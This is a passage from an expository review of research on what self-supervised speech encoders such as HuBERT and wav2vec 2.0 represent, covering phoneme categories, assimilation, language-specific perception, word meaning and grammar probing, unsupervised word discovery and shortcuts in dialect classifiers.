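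The third class stops a probe from using the [s] alone, but a linear probe can still add up several phonetic facts. Suppose a vector records with a 1 or a 0 whether the sound is aspirated (A), follows an [s] (S) and is a plosive (P), a consonant made by blocking the air completely. The probe can then compute scores of 2A + 2S for /p/, 1 for /b/ and 4S − 3P for the third class, and choose the class with the highest score.

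| Sound | A, S, P | Score for /p/ | Score for /b/ | Score for third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "p" of "peak" | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| "p" of "speak" | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "b" of "beak" | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| "n" of "snow" | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

This probe is always right, even though nothing in the vector groups the two "p" sounds together. Real encoders may well represent the information it uses. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* found separate directions for the features of the previous phone, and one of the features it examined marks hissing sounds such as [s]. So the experiment is good evidence that training on speech makes the relevant phonetic distinctions more prominent, but weak evidence that HuBERT has a category /p/.

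### Sounds that change before their neighbours

Speakers sometimes replace one phoneme with the sound of another. "Clean pan" often comes out as "clea[m] pan" because the lips close early for the [p]. Linguists call this assimilation, and listeners usually perceive "clean" without noticing the change. They are much less likely to do so when the next sound doesn't explain the change, as in "clea[m] spoon".

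Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, gave such sentences to a wav2vec 2.0 model. The model had also been trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech, so its behaviour can't be attributed to self-supervised training alone. They used 48 sentences in which the next word justified the change, 48 in which it did not, and 48 with normal pronunciation.

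The recogniser wrote the intended consonant more often when the next word justified the change, so the following sound mattered. But it also did so in 40% of the sentences where the change was unjustified. "Cleam" is not an English word, and a recogniser that favours real words would often write "clean" whatever came next. A second set of sentences used changes that produce another real word, so favouring real words no longer helped. "A quick ru[m] picks you up" could contain either "run" or "rum", while "a quick ru[m] does you good" can only contain "rum". On these sentences, the recogniser mostly wrote the word it would have written from the sound alone, and the next word made only a small difference. Playing a sentence about "a burst of activity" first, which makes "run" more likely, affects human listeners but had no effect on the recogniser.

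The recogniser transcribed "thi[m] packet" as "thin packet" but "thi[m] leaflet" as "thim leaflet". To find out what produced the correction, Pouw and colleagues ran the "leaflet" recording again, replacing the output of one network component at a time with its output from the "packet" recording. Replacing the output of early layers over the first consonant of "leaflet" was enough to turn "thim" into "thin", and replacing it over the whole word had no further effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the recogniser used the neighbouring consonant to make the correction.

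Some of this process may develop without text. Pouw and colleagues trained probes on ordinary speech to distinguish sounds such as /n/ and /m/, then applied them to the altered consonants. Where the recogniser had transcribed the intended consonant, the probes classified the sound as [m] in the early layers and as /n/ in the later ones. They report in a footnote that the version without text training gave similar results, except that the differences between conditions shrank in the last layers. That fits the tendency of those layers to return to something close to the input. However, the probes were trained on phoneme labels, and Pouw and colleagues leave a fuller test of text-free models to future work.

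The English plural ending also changes with the sound before it, as in "lips", which ends in [s], and "daughters", which ends in [z]. Gauthier and colleagues tested whether the change from "exist" to "exists" predicts the change from a noun to its plural. In wav2vec 2.0's original vectors, the analogy worked well for "lip" and "lips", where the ending sounds the same as in "exists", but mostly worse for pairs such as "daughter" and "daughters". With a probe trained to recognise words, the results varied much less between forms of the ending. Because [s] and [z] are separate phonemes in English, this tests something more abstract than phonemes, and without word training the ending's sound strongly influenced the results.

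### Sequences that a language allows

English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr". If a sound is halfway between "l" and "r", English speakers tend to hear an "r" after "t" and an "l" after "s". In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema tested whether wav2vec 2.0 has the same bias. They synthesised an eleven-step series from "lih" to "rih" in two voices and put a "t", an "s", a "v" or nothing in front. None of the resulting syllables was an English word, so the model could not rely on knowledge of particular words.

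For each ambiguous sound X, they measured how close its vector was to clear examples of the two endpoints:

sim(X, R) = 1 − D(X, R) / (D(X, R) + D(X, L))

where D is one minus the cosine similarity. If X is 0.1 from the clear "r" and 0.3 from the clear "l", the result is 0.75, and anything above 0.5 means that X is closer to the "r". In a version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on text, the switch from "l" to "r" came at step 4 after "t" but only at step 6 after "s", so an identical sound could fall on either side. The version trained only on audio had the same bias, though a weaker one, from about the fourth or fifth transformer layer. It was absent from an untrained network and from one trained on non-speech recordings.

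This is some of the clearest evidence that self-supervised training teaches an encoder something about a particular language. But the encoder may be learning which sounds tend to follow others rather than learning phoneme categories. Learning that r-like sounds often follow "t" helps a network fill gaps in English audio, and it can learn this without grouping any phones into phonemes. Czech words can begin with both "tl" and "sr", so an encoder trained on Czech should not have the bias. Testing this would be a useful check. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema call their experiments exploratory and ask for a wider range of contexts.

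A larger study, *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026), qualifies that result. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so *bǎ*, with a low tone, can mean "to take", while *bà*, with a falling tone, means "father". After a syllable that ends high, a low tone starts higher than usual, so it resembles a falling one. Listeners allow for this by being more likely to judge an in-between syllable as low when it follows a high ending. The researchers built about 192,000 test syllables from the voices of 40 speakers, in 14 steps from falling to low. They applied the same similarity formula to a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin.

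In that model, the preceding tone did not shift the similarities as it shifts listeners' judgements, in any layer. After further training on 178 hours of transcribed Mandarin, a small shift appeared in the later layers, mostly after one of the three preceding tones. Linear probes showed some effect of context in both versions, but their output never switched clearly from one tone to the other for syllables played in isolation, which human listeners judge without difficulty. Kirby and colleagues warn that their probes were trained on syllables in whole sentences, which may explain part of that failure.

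They suggest that tone is harder because so much else affects pitch, including the speaker's range, the intonation of the sentence and nearby consonants. The two studies also test different abilities. The "l" and "r" experiment requires knowing which sequences are common, which helps with filling gaps in the audio. The tone experiment requires undoing the effect of neighbouring sounds to recover the intended category. Predicting the audio may not require this, since the audio contains the altered tone.

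### Encoders and human listeners

Phonemes differ between languages, so an encoder that learns them should differ depending on the language it trains on. Human perception also varies with native language. Japanese speakers tend to confuse the English "r" and "l", and English speakers have trouble distinguishing the vowels of French *rue* ("street") and *roue* ("wheel").

An effect of the training language would not prove that an encoder has phonemes. Millet and Dunbar (2022), in *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?*, describe earlier work by Schatz and colleagues, in which a simple self-supervised model became less sensitive to the difference between "r" and "l" when trained on Japanese. The model had no abstract phone categories, so familiarity with the range of sounds in a language was enough to produce this effect.

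Millet and Dunbar compared encoders with 259 French-speaking and 280 English-speaking listeners. The listeners had taken ABX tests on 662 pairs of sounds from six languages. The researchers trained HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and an older encoder called CPC on 600 hours of either English or French, and also on a similar amount of non-speech audio. They used

Δ = distance(X, wrong choice) − distance(X, right choice)

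which is positive when the encoder passes the test and larger when the choice is easier. On short clips of English running speech, English-trained HuBERT passed 87% of the tests, against 80% for English listeners, 77% for MFCCs and 78% for HuBERT trained on non-speech audio. So training on speech clearly improved the distances.

The comparison between languages came next. For every pair of sounds, Millet and Dunbar computed

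encoder difference = average Δ when trained on French − average Δ when trained on English

listener difference = accuracy of French speakers − accuracy of English speakers

and then the correlation between the two across all the pairs. If training on French made an encoder better at the pairs that French speakers find easier, the correlation would be high. For HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, there was hardly any. CPC had a small effect. A recogniser trained on phoneme transcripts did much better on a set of vowels chosen to bring out differences between the two groups of listeners. Millet and Dunbar concluded that HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 develop a universal space for speech sounds rather than one suited to a language.

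The encoders were good at predicting which individual recordings listeners would find difficult, but worse than MFCCs at predicting the difficulty of each pair of sounds, averaged over recordings. *Predicting non-native speech perception using the Perceptual Assimilation Model* also finds that an encoder misses part of how people perceive speech. It covers French and English speakers' perception of 61 vowels from six languages, and the native phonemes to which listeners assign the foreign vowels predict their performance better than wav2vec 2.0's detailed phonetic representations do.

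### What distances miss

Later research suggests that Millet and Dunbar's conclusion depended on their use of distances. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) compares wav2vec 2.0 models trained on 831 hours of Dutch, 960 hours of English, 100,000 hours of parliamentary speech in 23 languages, and 600 hours of non-speech sound. It tests how well each model represents 37 Dutch phones, using probes evaluated on speakers whose recordings were not used to fit them.

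The Dutch model had a clear advantage on linear probes and on silhouette scores after a projection fitted to the phone labels. Its advantage was much less clear on ABX tests and on silhouette scores along the directions of greatest variation. The team suggests that knowledge of a particular language may occupy a small set of directions that a probe can find but that have little effect on overall distances. An ABX test like Millet and Dunbar's could easily miss this knowledge.

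The team also fine-tuned each model on 78 hours of transcribed Dutch and measured the percentage of words it got wrong.

| Audio used before fine-tuning | Read speech like the fine-tuning data | Audiobooks | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10.4% | 15.4% | 65.6% |
| 23 languages, including Dutch | 12.7% | 23.1% | 78.8% |
| English | 21.5% | 32.3% | 84.4% |
| Non-speech | 43.5% | 58.6% | 94.9% |

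Training on Dutch instead of English halved word recognition errors on both kinds of read speech. Not all of this gain comes from the language, because the Dutch training data included conversation, unlike the English audiobooks, and partly came from the same collections as the first two test sets. Recognising words also requires more than phonemes, so the phone results are closer to the question. The team considers the benefit there small, because Dutch shares many phones with English and the other European languages. The benefit was most visible in vowels more specific to Dutch, such as the long rounded [yː] and [øː].

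Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) found the same in a wider comparison, *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*. They probed wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese, using speech in those four languages and Thai. Phones and tones were easier to identify when the training and test languages matched. The gap opened around layers 4 to 6, where accuracy kept rising for the matching language but levelled off or fell for the others. There was no such gap for speaker identity, so the gain is specific to linguistic categories. But the gain was largest for Vietnamese, whose model had trained on 13,000 hours of speech, far more than the English and Mandarin models. Gubian and colleagues describe the gain as fairly small in most cases, and conclude that what these models learn is mostly independent of the language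 they trained on.

The training language therefore has a modest effect on the middle and later layers, which means the encoders are not purely universal. This effect could reflect learned phonemes or familiarity with the language's typical sounds and sequences.

### Which contrasts depend on the training language

The pattern of errors may be more informative than the average. In *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities*, Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues (2024) looked at Hindi plosives. Where English has /t/ and /d/, Hindi has eight consonants, each dental (tongue against the teeth) or retroflex (tongue curled back), voiced or unvoiced, and aspirated or unaspirated. English speakers learning Hindi have the most trouble with tongue position, then with voicing, and little trouble with aspiration.

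One study trained linear classifiers to identify phonemes from the representations of two wav2vec 2.0 models, one trained on about 1,000 hours of English and the other on 4,200 hours of Hindi. Each phoneme had at most 67 examples. When the classifiers had to choose among all 72 Hindi phonemes, accuracy in the best layer was 10 points higher with the Hindi model than with the English model. On English speech, accuracy was 3 points higher with the English model.

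They then narrowed each choice to two sounds that differed in only one way. Both models separated dental from retroflex sounds well, and voiced from unvoiced ones, though English listeners find these distinctions hardest. On aspiration, which should have been the easiest, the English model was 25 points behind the other model. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wav2vec 2.0 does learn something specific to a language, but that what it learns is structured differently from human perception.

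The aspiration gap has two plausible explanations. Aspiration does not distinguish words in English, so an encoder that learned English phonemes might well confuse Hindi *pal* and *phal*. On this explanation, the English model follows the English phoneme system more closely than English listeners do. But the Hindi sounds also include voiced aspirated consonants, which English lacks, and poor performance on them would only reflect unfamiliar acoustics. We can't tell from the three-way comparison how much each contributes to the gap.

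Neighbouring sounds may also explain why HuBERT detected aspiration almost perfectly in the English "peak" and "speak" test. An unaspirated "p" in those recordings always came after an "s", which the network could represent. In Hindi, the neighbouring sounds don't show whether a consonant is aspirated.

The Hindi model is also an imperfect comparison. It started from the English model's weights and continued training on Hindi, so Rodriguez and colleagues say it is better described as bilingual. It was trained on more speech in total, which could account for some of the 10 points. Gubian and colleagues found the same kind of advantage using separately trained models for each language, so starting from the English model is unlikely to be the only cause.

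Encoders can also handle sounds far outside their training languages. In *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants*, Taguchi, Le Ferrand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on transcribed speech in Glui and West !Xoon, two languages of southern Africa with many click consonants. The fine-tuned models were consistently more accurate on clicks than on other sounds. Together with the regular feature directions that Choi and colleagues found for phones absent from English, this suggests that encoders do not force foreign sounds into the categories of their training language. However, the models learned to recognise clicks with the help of transcripts, and a click's sharp burst may simply be easy to recognise.

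### Changing the language or the training task

Another way to test for phonemes is to switch languages partway through training. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained HuBERT on recordings of parents talking to young children, first in one language and then in another. They tested the models on English with the triphone version of ABX, using distances in the ninth layer.

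Models that began with Japanese or French and then trained on English never matched those trained on English from the start. Models with long training in English got worse at English after switching entirely to another language. So the training language affects HuBERT's distances, at least with only 80 to 107 hours of speech per language. This qualifies the universal space that Millet and Dunbar described, though Koga and colleagues tested accuracy in English, while Millet and Dunbar tested whether an encoder's difficulties match those of a group of listeners.

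The effects did not resemble human learning. People usually find a second language harder the later they start, but the models generally did as well or better on English after longer training in the first language. Koga and colleagues interpret this as evidence that phone discrimination improves with more training, whatever the language. If an encoder were learning the phonemes of Japanese, more training on Japanese should, if anything, make it worse at distinguishing English "r" from "l".

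The training task may matter more than the language. Infants can tell apart many foreign sounds, but lose much of this ability by about their first birthday while improving on their own language. Yoo (2026), in *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing*, looked for this pattern in small networks of about 7 million parameters, each trained ten times from different random starts. Some learned to rebuild hidden parts of a mel spectrogram, and others to pick out the next frame from a set of candidates. The table gives ABX accuracy in the first layer after training on English speech addressed to children.

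| Representation | English sounds | Mandarin sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram, no network | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| Network trained to rebuild hidden frames | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Network trained to pick the next frame | 74.2% | 75.8% |

Training to reconstruct the spectrogram made the sounds of both languages harder to discriminate than in the raw input, especially in Mandarin. Training to pick the next frame made them easier to discriminate, again with the larger change in Mandarin. Infants improve in one language and get worse in the other, but neither task produced this pattern, nor did six other training set-ups, including one that added training on word labels.

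When Yoo trained networks to rebuild spectrograms of read speech in English, French or Mandarin, their accuracy was about 2 points higher on the language they were trained on than on the others. But Mandarin discrimination fell by nearly 5 points even in the networks trained on Mandarin, so most of the decline came from the difficulty of the sounds. Testing only an English network would have made this decline look like specialisation in English.

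Each of these networks processed just 11 hours of speech, and HuBERT's task of predicting cluster labels differs from both of Yoo's, so we can learn more from the results about how such tests can mislead than about what HuBERT has learned. Yoo also found that with only three copies of each network, a researcher would have missed one of the effects 30% of the time. Koga and colleagues averaged two copies, and the comparisons of Hindi, Dutch and the other languages used a single model for each.

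## Do the encoders represent words, grammar and meaning as well as sound?

A word's pronunciation usually reveals neither its meaning nor its grammatical role. "Dog" and "puppy" mean nearly the same thing but share no phonemes, while "dog" and "dig" differ by one vowel and have unrelated meanings. An encoder that organised words by meaning would place "dog" nearer to "puppy", and one that organised them by sound would place it nearer to "dig".

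### Words that sound alike and words that mean the same

Choi and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with six encoders, including the base and large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. To find words that sound alike, they looked up pronunciations in a dictionary and computed

d = phonemes to add, remove or replace / phonemes in the longer word

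"Dog" and "dig" have three phonemes each and differ in one, so d is 0.33. Only about one in a thousand random word pairs has a d of 0.4 or less, so Choi and colleagues set 0.4 as the limit for near-homophones. "Bread" and "braids" just qualify, at 0.4, but "socks" and "saxon" do not, at 0.5.

The researchers ran the audio of each word through each encoder on its own and compared the averaged vectors by cosine similarity, using random pairs as the baseline. Near-homophones were more similar than synonyms at every layer of every encoder. Synonyms were somewhat more similar than random pairs, so meaning affected similarity, but far less than sound did. The pattern was nearly identical when the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the five speakers with the most recordings, so differences between voices do not explain it.

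The comparison slightly favors sound over meaning, because the near-homophones are the most similar-sounding 0.1% of pairs, while WordNet's synonyms can be loose. For example, WordNet groups "study" with "take" because people can study or take a subject, but an encoder that represented meaning well would not place those two words very close together. The gap between near-homophones and synonyms was large and consistent, though, so stricter synonyms would probably narrow it without reversing it.

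The result also doesn't show whether the encoders learn phonemes or acoustics, because the study only separates a word's form from its meaning. Choi and colleagues defined closeness by comparing strings of phonemes, so "bat" is exactly as far from "pat" as from "sat", however different the recordings sound. Words with similar phoneme strings also have similar audio, so an encoder that stored abstract phonemes and one that stored only acoustic detail would both place "dog" near "dig".

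Choi and colleagues also paired English words with words from six other languages. The encoders again represented translations more similarly than random pairs, and this was true even of WavLM, which was trained only on English. The researchers suggest that encoders may have a limited ability to translate. But translations often sound alike, as English "music" and Italian *musica* do, so this could be another effect of sound.

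### A test of meaning that word counts can pass

Encoders do very well on tests of understanding, which is odd if distances mostly reflect sound. One common test is intent classification, in which a classifier predicts what a speaker wants from a spoken command. Earlier work reported over 99% accuracy with frozen encoders on Fluent Speech Commands, a set of 30,000 recordings with 31 intents.

Choi and colleagues checked whether this task requires knowing what words mean. They replaced each recording with a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs, which leaves out word order and word meanings. With the vocabulary "blue", "sea", "is" and "red", for example, "blue sea is blue" becomes [2, 1, 1, 0]. They then used these counts to train a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests.

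The decision tree got 100% on Fluent Speech Commands, both on the standard split and on one that kept test speakers out of the training set. It matched or beat the encoders in almost every other comparison, including on a second dataset of smart-light commands. A high score on these tasks can therefore come from recognising a few key words, so these datasets can't be used to tell whether the encoders represent meaning. The decision tree's scores don't show that the encoders fail to represent it, because the tree was given the correct words and the encoders had to work from audio.

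Pasad and colleagues used a task that word counts handle less well. They compared people's ratings of how similar 638 pairs of sentences were in meaning with the cosine similarity of the encoders' representations of the spoken sentences. The share of words that two sentences had in common correlated with the ratings at 0.4. The best encoder layers scored at least 50% higher, up to 0.64, against 0.77 for a text model. This is better evidence that the encoders represent meaning, but counting shared words is a weak baseline here because it treats "dog" and "dogs" as unrelated, while an encoder would find them similar from their sound alone.

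### Sentences that differ in one word

Probes give more favourable results, at least for grammar. In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 16 speech models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a single word or ending, with only one acceptable. They used a speech synthesiser to turn 116,300 written pairs into audio. The pairs cover 67 grammar tasks and four concept tasks, such as what people use an object for. For each layer, they averaged the vectors over the sentence and trained a linear probe to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Guessing would score 50%.

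| What the task tests | Acceptable sentence | Change that makes it unacceptable | Accuracy of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Mark figured out that most governments appreciate Steve | "that" becomes "who" | Over 90% |
| Structure and meaning together | Even Suzanne has really joked around | "really" becomes "ever" | Over 90% |
| Word forms | The hospital appreciates Claire | "hospital" becomes "hospitals" | 80–90% |
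| Concepts | A kettle is used for boiling | "kettle" becomes "hammer" | Around 60% |

He and colleagues took several steps to keep differences in sound from deciding the result. They used one synthetic voice throughout, and checked samples by ear for glitches and for errors that the synthesiser had silently corrected. They also tested untrained networks, which scored above chance on the grammar tasks and close to chance on the concept tasks. To allow for this, they computed an adjusted score:

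adjusted score = trained accuracy · (1 + (0.5 − untrained accuracy) / 0.5)

An encoder that scored 90% would drop to 72% if its untrained version scored 60%. On this measure too, the self-supervised encoders' scores rose up to the upper-middle layers and then fell. Random vectors used in place of the encoder's scored at chance, and so did EnCodec, which compresses audio without any linguistic goal.

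These controls don't rule out one shortcut. In a task built from pairs like the one about Suzanne, the unacceptable sentence contains "ever" and the acceptable one doesn't, so a probe could get nearly everything right by detecting that word, without knowing where English allows it. The problem arises because the probe is trained on the answers. Researchers avoid it when they use minimal pairs to test which sentence a language model finds more probable, since the model gets no such training. The concept tasks, where accuracy collapses, have no such marker, since "kettle" is fine in many sentences and wrong in others. A fairer test would train the probe on sentences in which "ever" is sometimes right, as in "Only Suzanne has ever joked around". The high scores on sentence structure are therefore weaker evidence of grammar than they seem, and the gap between grammar and concepts may partly reflect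 how easily a probe can solve each task by detecting a word.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues found evidence for grammar that does not depend on marker words. They fitted a projection of their Dutch models' word vectors so that the distance between two words matched the number of grammatical links between them. They could then reconstruct some of each sentence's grammatical structure, and confirmed that their scores did not simply reflect which words were adjacent. The grammar score was the only one of their nine measures that improved consistently when they doubled the training from 100,000 to 200,000 steps, so the models may not have finished learning grammar.

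He and colleagues found information about sentence structure from the lower-middle layers onwards, most strongly in the upper-middle ones. Information about word forms emerged in later layers, and information about concepts was weak in every layer. The probes on self-supervised encoders did best about half a second before the word that made the sentence right or wrong. The researchers point out that this is not prediction, because a frame's vector can contain information about later words.

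The self-supervised encoders also matched or beat encoders trained for speech recognition on all four kinds of task. He et al. suggest that learning to transcribe favours the surface form of words over abstract grammar. But the two groups also differed in size, design and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on transcripts.

### How both results can hold

The two results need not conflict, because Choi and colleagues measured distances while He and colleagues measured what a probe can decode. As with Anna's and Ben's vowels, a small part of the vector could hold a word's meaning while a much larger part that represents sound determined the distances.

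The studies also used different inputs, since Choi and colleagues tested isolated words and He and colleagues tested whole sentences. Sauter and colleagues removed that difference by applying both kinds of measure to isolated words in wav2vec 2.0. They built nine groups of words related in meaning, such as vegetables, vehicles and emotions, and chose words within each group that sounded different. After a projection fitted to the groups, the seventh layer had silhouette scores of 0.50 for concrete groups and 0.54 for abstract ones. BERT, the text model, scored 0.52 and 0.34 at its eleventh layer. A speech model can therefore contain directions that separate words by meaning even when its distances mostly follow sound.

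These scores may be too high because the projection was fitted to only 117 words. The team's test with similar-sounding words had the same weakness. The differences between models are more informative than the scores, and Sauter and colleagues found a surprising result about pictures when they compared the models.

### Adding pictures

Training on images as well as speech does not necessarily teach an encoder more about meaning. Sauter and colleagues tested this with FaST-VGS+, which starts from wav2vec 2.0 and continues training by matching spoken captions to the pictures they describe. Its vectors became more like those of text models, but mainly because different recordings of the same word moved closer together. Synonyms became slightly less similar in the later layers, and clusters of related words became much weaker, with best-layer scores of 0.14 for abstract groups and 0.21 for concrete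 ones. Training with pictures raised both scores in BERT.

This makes sense if recognising the words is enough to match a caption to a picture. The network can learn that the sound "dog" goes with images of dogs without moving "dog" closer to "puppy". The layers that changed most during the extra training lost the most semantic clustering, which suggests that the training overwrote some of what wav2vec 2.0 had learned.

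Pasad and colleagues had earlier found that encoders trained with pictures, including FaST-VGS+, were better than speech-only versions at telling words apart, finding word boundaries and judging sentence similarity. This is compatible with what Sauter and colleagues found, because better word recognition would help with all three tasks. But they tested only one visually trained speech encoder, so the loss of meaning may be specific to that encoder's training.

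### Sorting recordings into a vocabulary

Distances matter in practice when there are no labels to train a probe with. In word discovery, for example, software has to build a vocabulary from untranscribed speech by cutting the recordings into words and grouping the pieces that are the same word. Such a system would be useful for languages that people rarely write down.

Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025), in *Unsupervised Lexicon Learning from Speech Is Limited by Representations Rather Than Clustering*, investigated what limits these systems. They supplied the correct word boundaries, so only the vectors and the clustering method could cause errors, and set the number of clusters to about the number of distinct words. They then replaced one component at a time with an ideal version. The table shows purity, the share of recordings that match the most common word in their cluster, for English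 audiobooks represented by WavLM.

| Set-up | k-means on averaged vectors | Graph clustering on sequences of cluster numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| Clustering starts from the correct groups | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| All recordings of a word have nearly identical representations | 100% | 100% |

The result in the last row is almost inevitable, since any reasonable method can group near-copies. In the more informative middle row, both methods began with a perfect vocabulary and then moved recordings out of the right clusters, because some recordings of a word lay closer to other words than to their own. Better clustering helped a little in other experiments, but no combination reached 90% purity.

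The encoder's training language made a larger difference. Using the same clustering method on Mandarin recordings, Slabbert and colleagues reached a purity of 64% with the English-only WavLM, 68% with a HuBERT trained on 147 languages and 83% with a HuBERT trained on Mandarin. The Mandarin HuBERT is larger than the multilingual one, but WavLM is as large as the Mandarin HuBERT, so size alone cannot explain the Mandarin model's higher purity. Its advantage is much bigger than the one researchers found for individual phones. Small improvements in how an encoder represents each phone could add up over a whole word, or the encoder could be learning the words themselves.

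Huo and Dunbar provide evidence that HuBERT encodes information about words beyond the phonemes they contain. They estimated the average effect of each phoneme on HuBERT's and wav2vec 2.0's vectors and subtracted it from every frame. In HuBERT's ninth layer, this cut the accuracy of a phoneme probe from 86% to 28%, but a word probe was still most accurate in the same layers as before. When they then subtracted the effect of each sequence of three phonemes, accuracy on words of three to six phonemes fell substantially. In HuBERT's ninth and tenth layers, however, it stayed well above the accuracy of guessing the most common word for each sequence.

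A frame therefore contains information about the word around it beyond the sounds next to it. Huo and Dunbar caution that the network might be combining phonemes over a longer stretch rather than representing specific words. Either way, the information is about the word's identity rather than its meaning.

Subtracting the phonemes also improved word discovery. In one set-up, the average difference between the phonemes of two recordings in the same cluster fell from 51% to 46%. This fits the idea that information about individual phonemes had been obscuring information about words. The method needs phoneme labels, so it would not help with a language without transcripts. Subtracting sequences of three phonemes made the results worse, probably because those sequences help to locate word boundaries.

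### Singular and plural

A word's forms involve both sound and meaning, since "shirt" and "shirts" differ by one phoneme and one grammatical property. To score analogies between word forms, such as the one from "exists" to "lips", Gauthier and colleagues ranked all 334,008 words in their recordings by closeness to the vector that the analogy predicted. They did this for both wav2vec 2.0's own vectors and those of their word probe. A rank of 0 is perfect, and using the difference between two random words gave an average rank of about 94,000. That baseline is easy to beat because "cheeses" already sounds much like "cheese".

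To find out what the analogies depend on, they used pairs that only look like a word and its plural, such as "though" and "those" or "beside" and "besides". In wav2vec 2.0's own vectors, the average rank was 6.7 for real plurals and 76 for these false pairs. With the word probe, the average rank was 1 for real plurals and 8.4 for false ones. The probe also did much better than wav2vec 2.0's own vectors on analogies from nouns to verbs, which share the sound of the ending but not its grammatical role. Optimising for word recognition therefore made the vectors less sensitive to grammar.

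The probe did not treat every final "s" sound alike, though. Under the rule that gives "dogs" a [z], adding the regular ending to "bay" makes "bays", not "base". Gauthier and colleagues built 35 such choices, and in most of them the analogy pointed to the regular form every time. The probe's vectors follow a rule about which ending fits which word, whether or not the ending means anything. This rule is more abstract than acoustic similarity because it covers three different pronunciations of the ending. But the probe was trained on word labels, so the result shows what wav2vec 2.0 makes available for recognising words rather than how it arranges words by default. The study also covers only one English ending.

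### Meaning across languages

A probe needs more than the sounds of words to match a spoken sentence to its translation. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier tested this matching in 76 languages in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (November 2026). They averaged the encoder's vectors over each recording and trained a linear map from this average to a text model's vector for the English version of the sentence. The score is how often the English test sentence closest to the map's output is the right one.

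The best encoder, w2v-BERT 2.0, found the right sentence 47% of the time on recordings by many speakers in 40 languages, using one map shared by all the languages. In trials on eight languages, MFCCs, an untrained network and a method that matched sentences by length all scored below 1%. With maps trained without the language being tested, OmniASR's largest encoder scored 33%, slightly more than the 30% it reached with maps trained on each language separately.

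Names sound similar in many languages, so they can reveal which sentences match. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier therefore replaced every name in the English sentences with a general phrase such as "the place". The two strongest encoders still scored 33% and 31% on languages left out of training, against 6% for the English-only WavLM. Other shared words, such as loanwords, may have helped, but this is the best evidence so far that self-supervised training can produce something like meaning. Those two encoders were trained on over four million hours of speech, and the weaker ones scored only 7 to 14% without names. Base HuBERT, trained on 960 hours of English, would probably not do as well as the strongest two.

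Krahn and Fosler-Lussier found that training OmniASR's largest encoder on transcripts raised its score from 30% to 76% on a task that depends more on meaning than on grammar. This is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that self-supervised encoders match those trained for speech recognition. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier's comparison is a cleaner test of what transcripts add, because it uses the same encoder before and after that training.

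Scores also depended on the recordings. The English-only WavLM averaged 48% on Bible readings with one speaker per language, against 13% on the multi-speaker recordings. WavLM had not trained on any of those languages, so it is unlikely to have understood the verses. The Bible probes had more sentences to learn from, which may explain part of the rise. But maps shared across languages did far worse than separate ones on these recordings, and Krahn and Fosler-Lussier conclude that the separate maps relied on regularities in one person's voice and recording set-up. A map can learn how a particular narrator pronounces particular words, which helps with new verses from that narrator but not with anyone else's speech.

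## Do dialect classifiers built on these encoders recognise the dialect or the speaker?

Learning a speaker's voice can do more harm in a study of dialects than in a study of meaning. Abdullah, Baas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Voice Conversion Improves Cross-Domain Robustness for Spoken Arabic Dialect Identification* that most people speak only one dialect natively, so the recordings of each dialect come from a separate group of people. Anything that identifies the person therefore identifies the dialect too. Shen and colleagues' speaker probe showed that speech encoders keep plenty of information about the speaker, so a classifier trained on an encoder's vectors could do well without using the vowels at all.

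### Why dialect recordings invite shortcuts

Kuparinen took the Finnish recordings from the *Samples of Spoken Finnish*, a collection of 99 interviews from 50 places, mostly from the 1960s. Dividing them into eight dialect areas leaves about 12 interviews for each. The 2021 Finnish classifier distinguishes 23 dialects in the same collection, which leaves about four interviews for each.

A classifier can easily memorise so few speakers. Kuparinen's Finnish classifier receives up to 1,536 numbers for each utterance. If we represent each of its 80 or so training speakers by their average vector, a linear classifier can separate those points in 1,536 dimensions however they are labelled, unless the points happen to be affinely dependent. In principle, then, it could sort the speakers into eight groups even if someone had assigned the groups at random.

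A classifier can also identify the dialect from the recording equipment or the speaking style. The Norwegian collection that Kuparinen used pools old interviews from four universities, and their sound quality is uneven. If one university had recorded most of a region, a classifier could recognise that region by the university's equipment. Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen combined four collections of North Sámi speech, in which about 30% of the utterances are read aloud and the rest are spontaneous. All the read speech comes from two of the four dialects, Western and Eastern Finnmark. A classifier that could only tell read speech from spontaneous speech would therefore do better than guessing.

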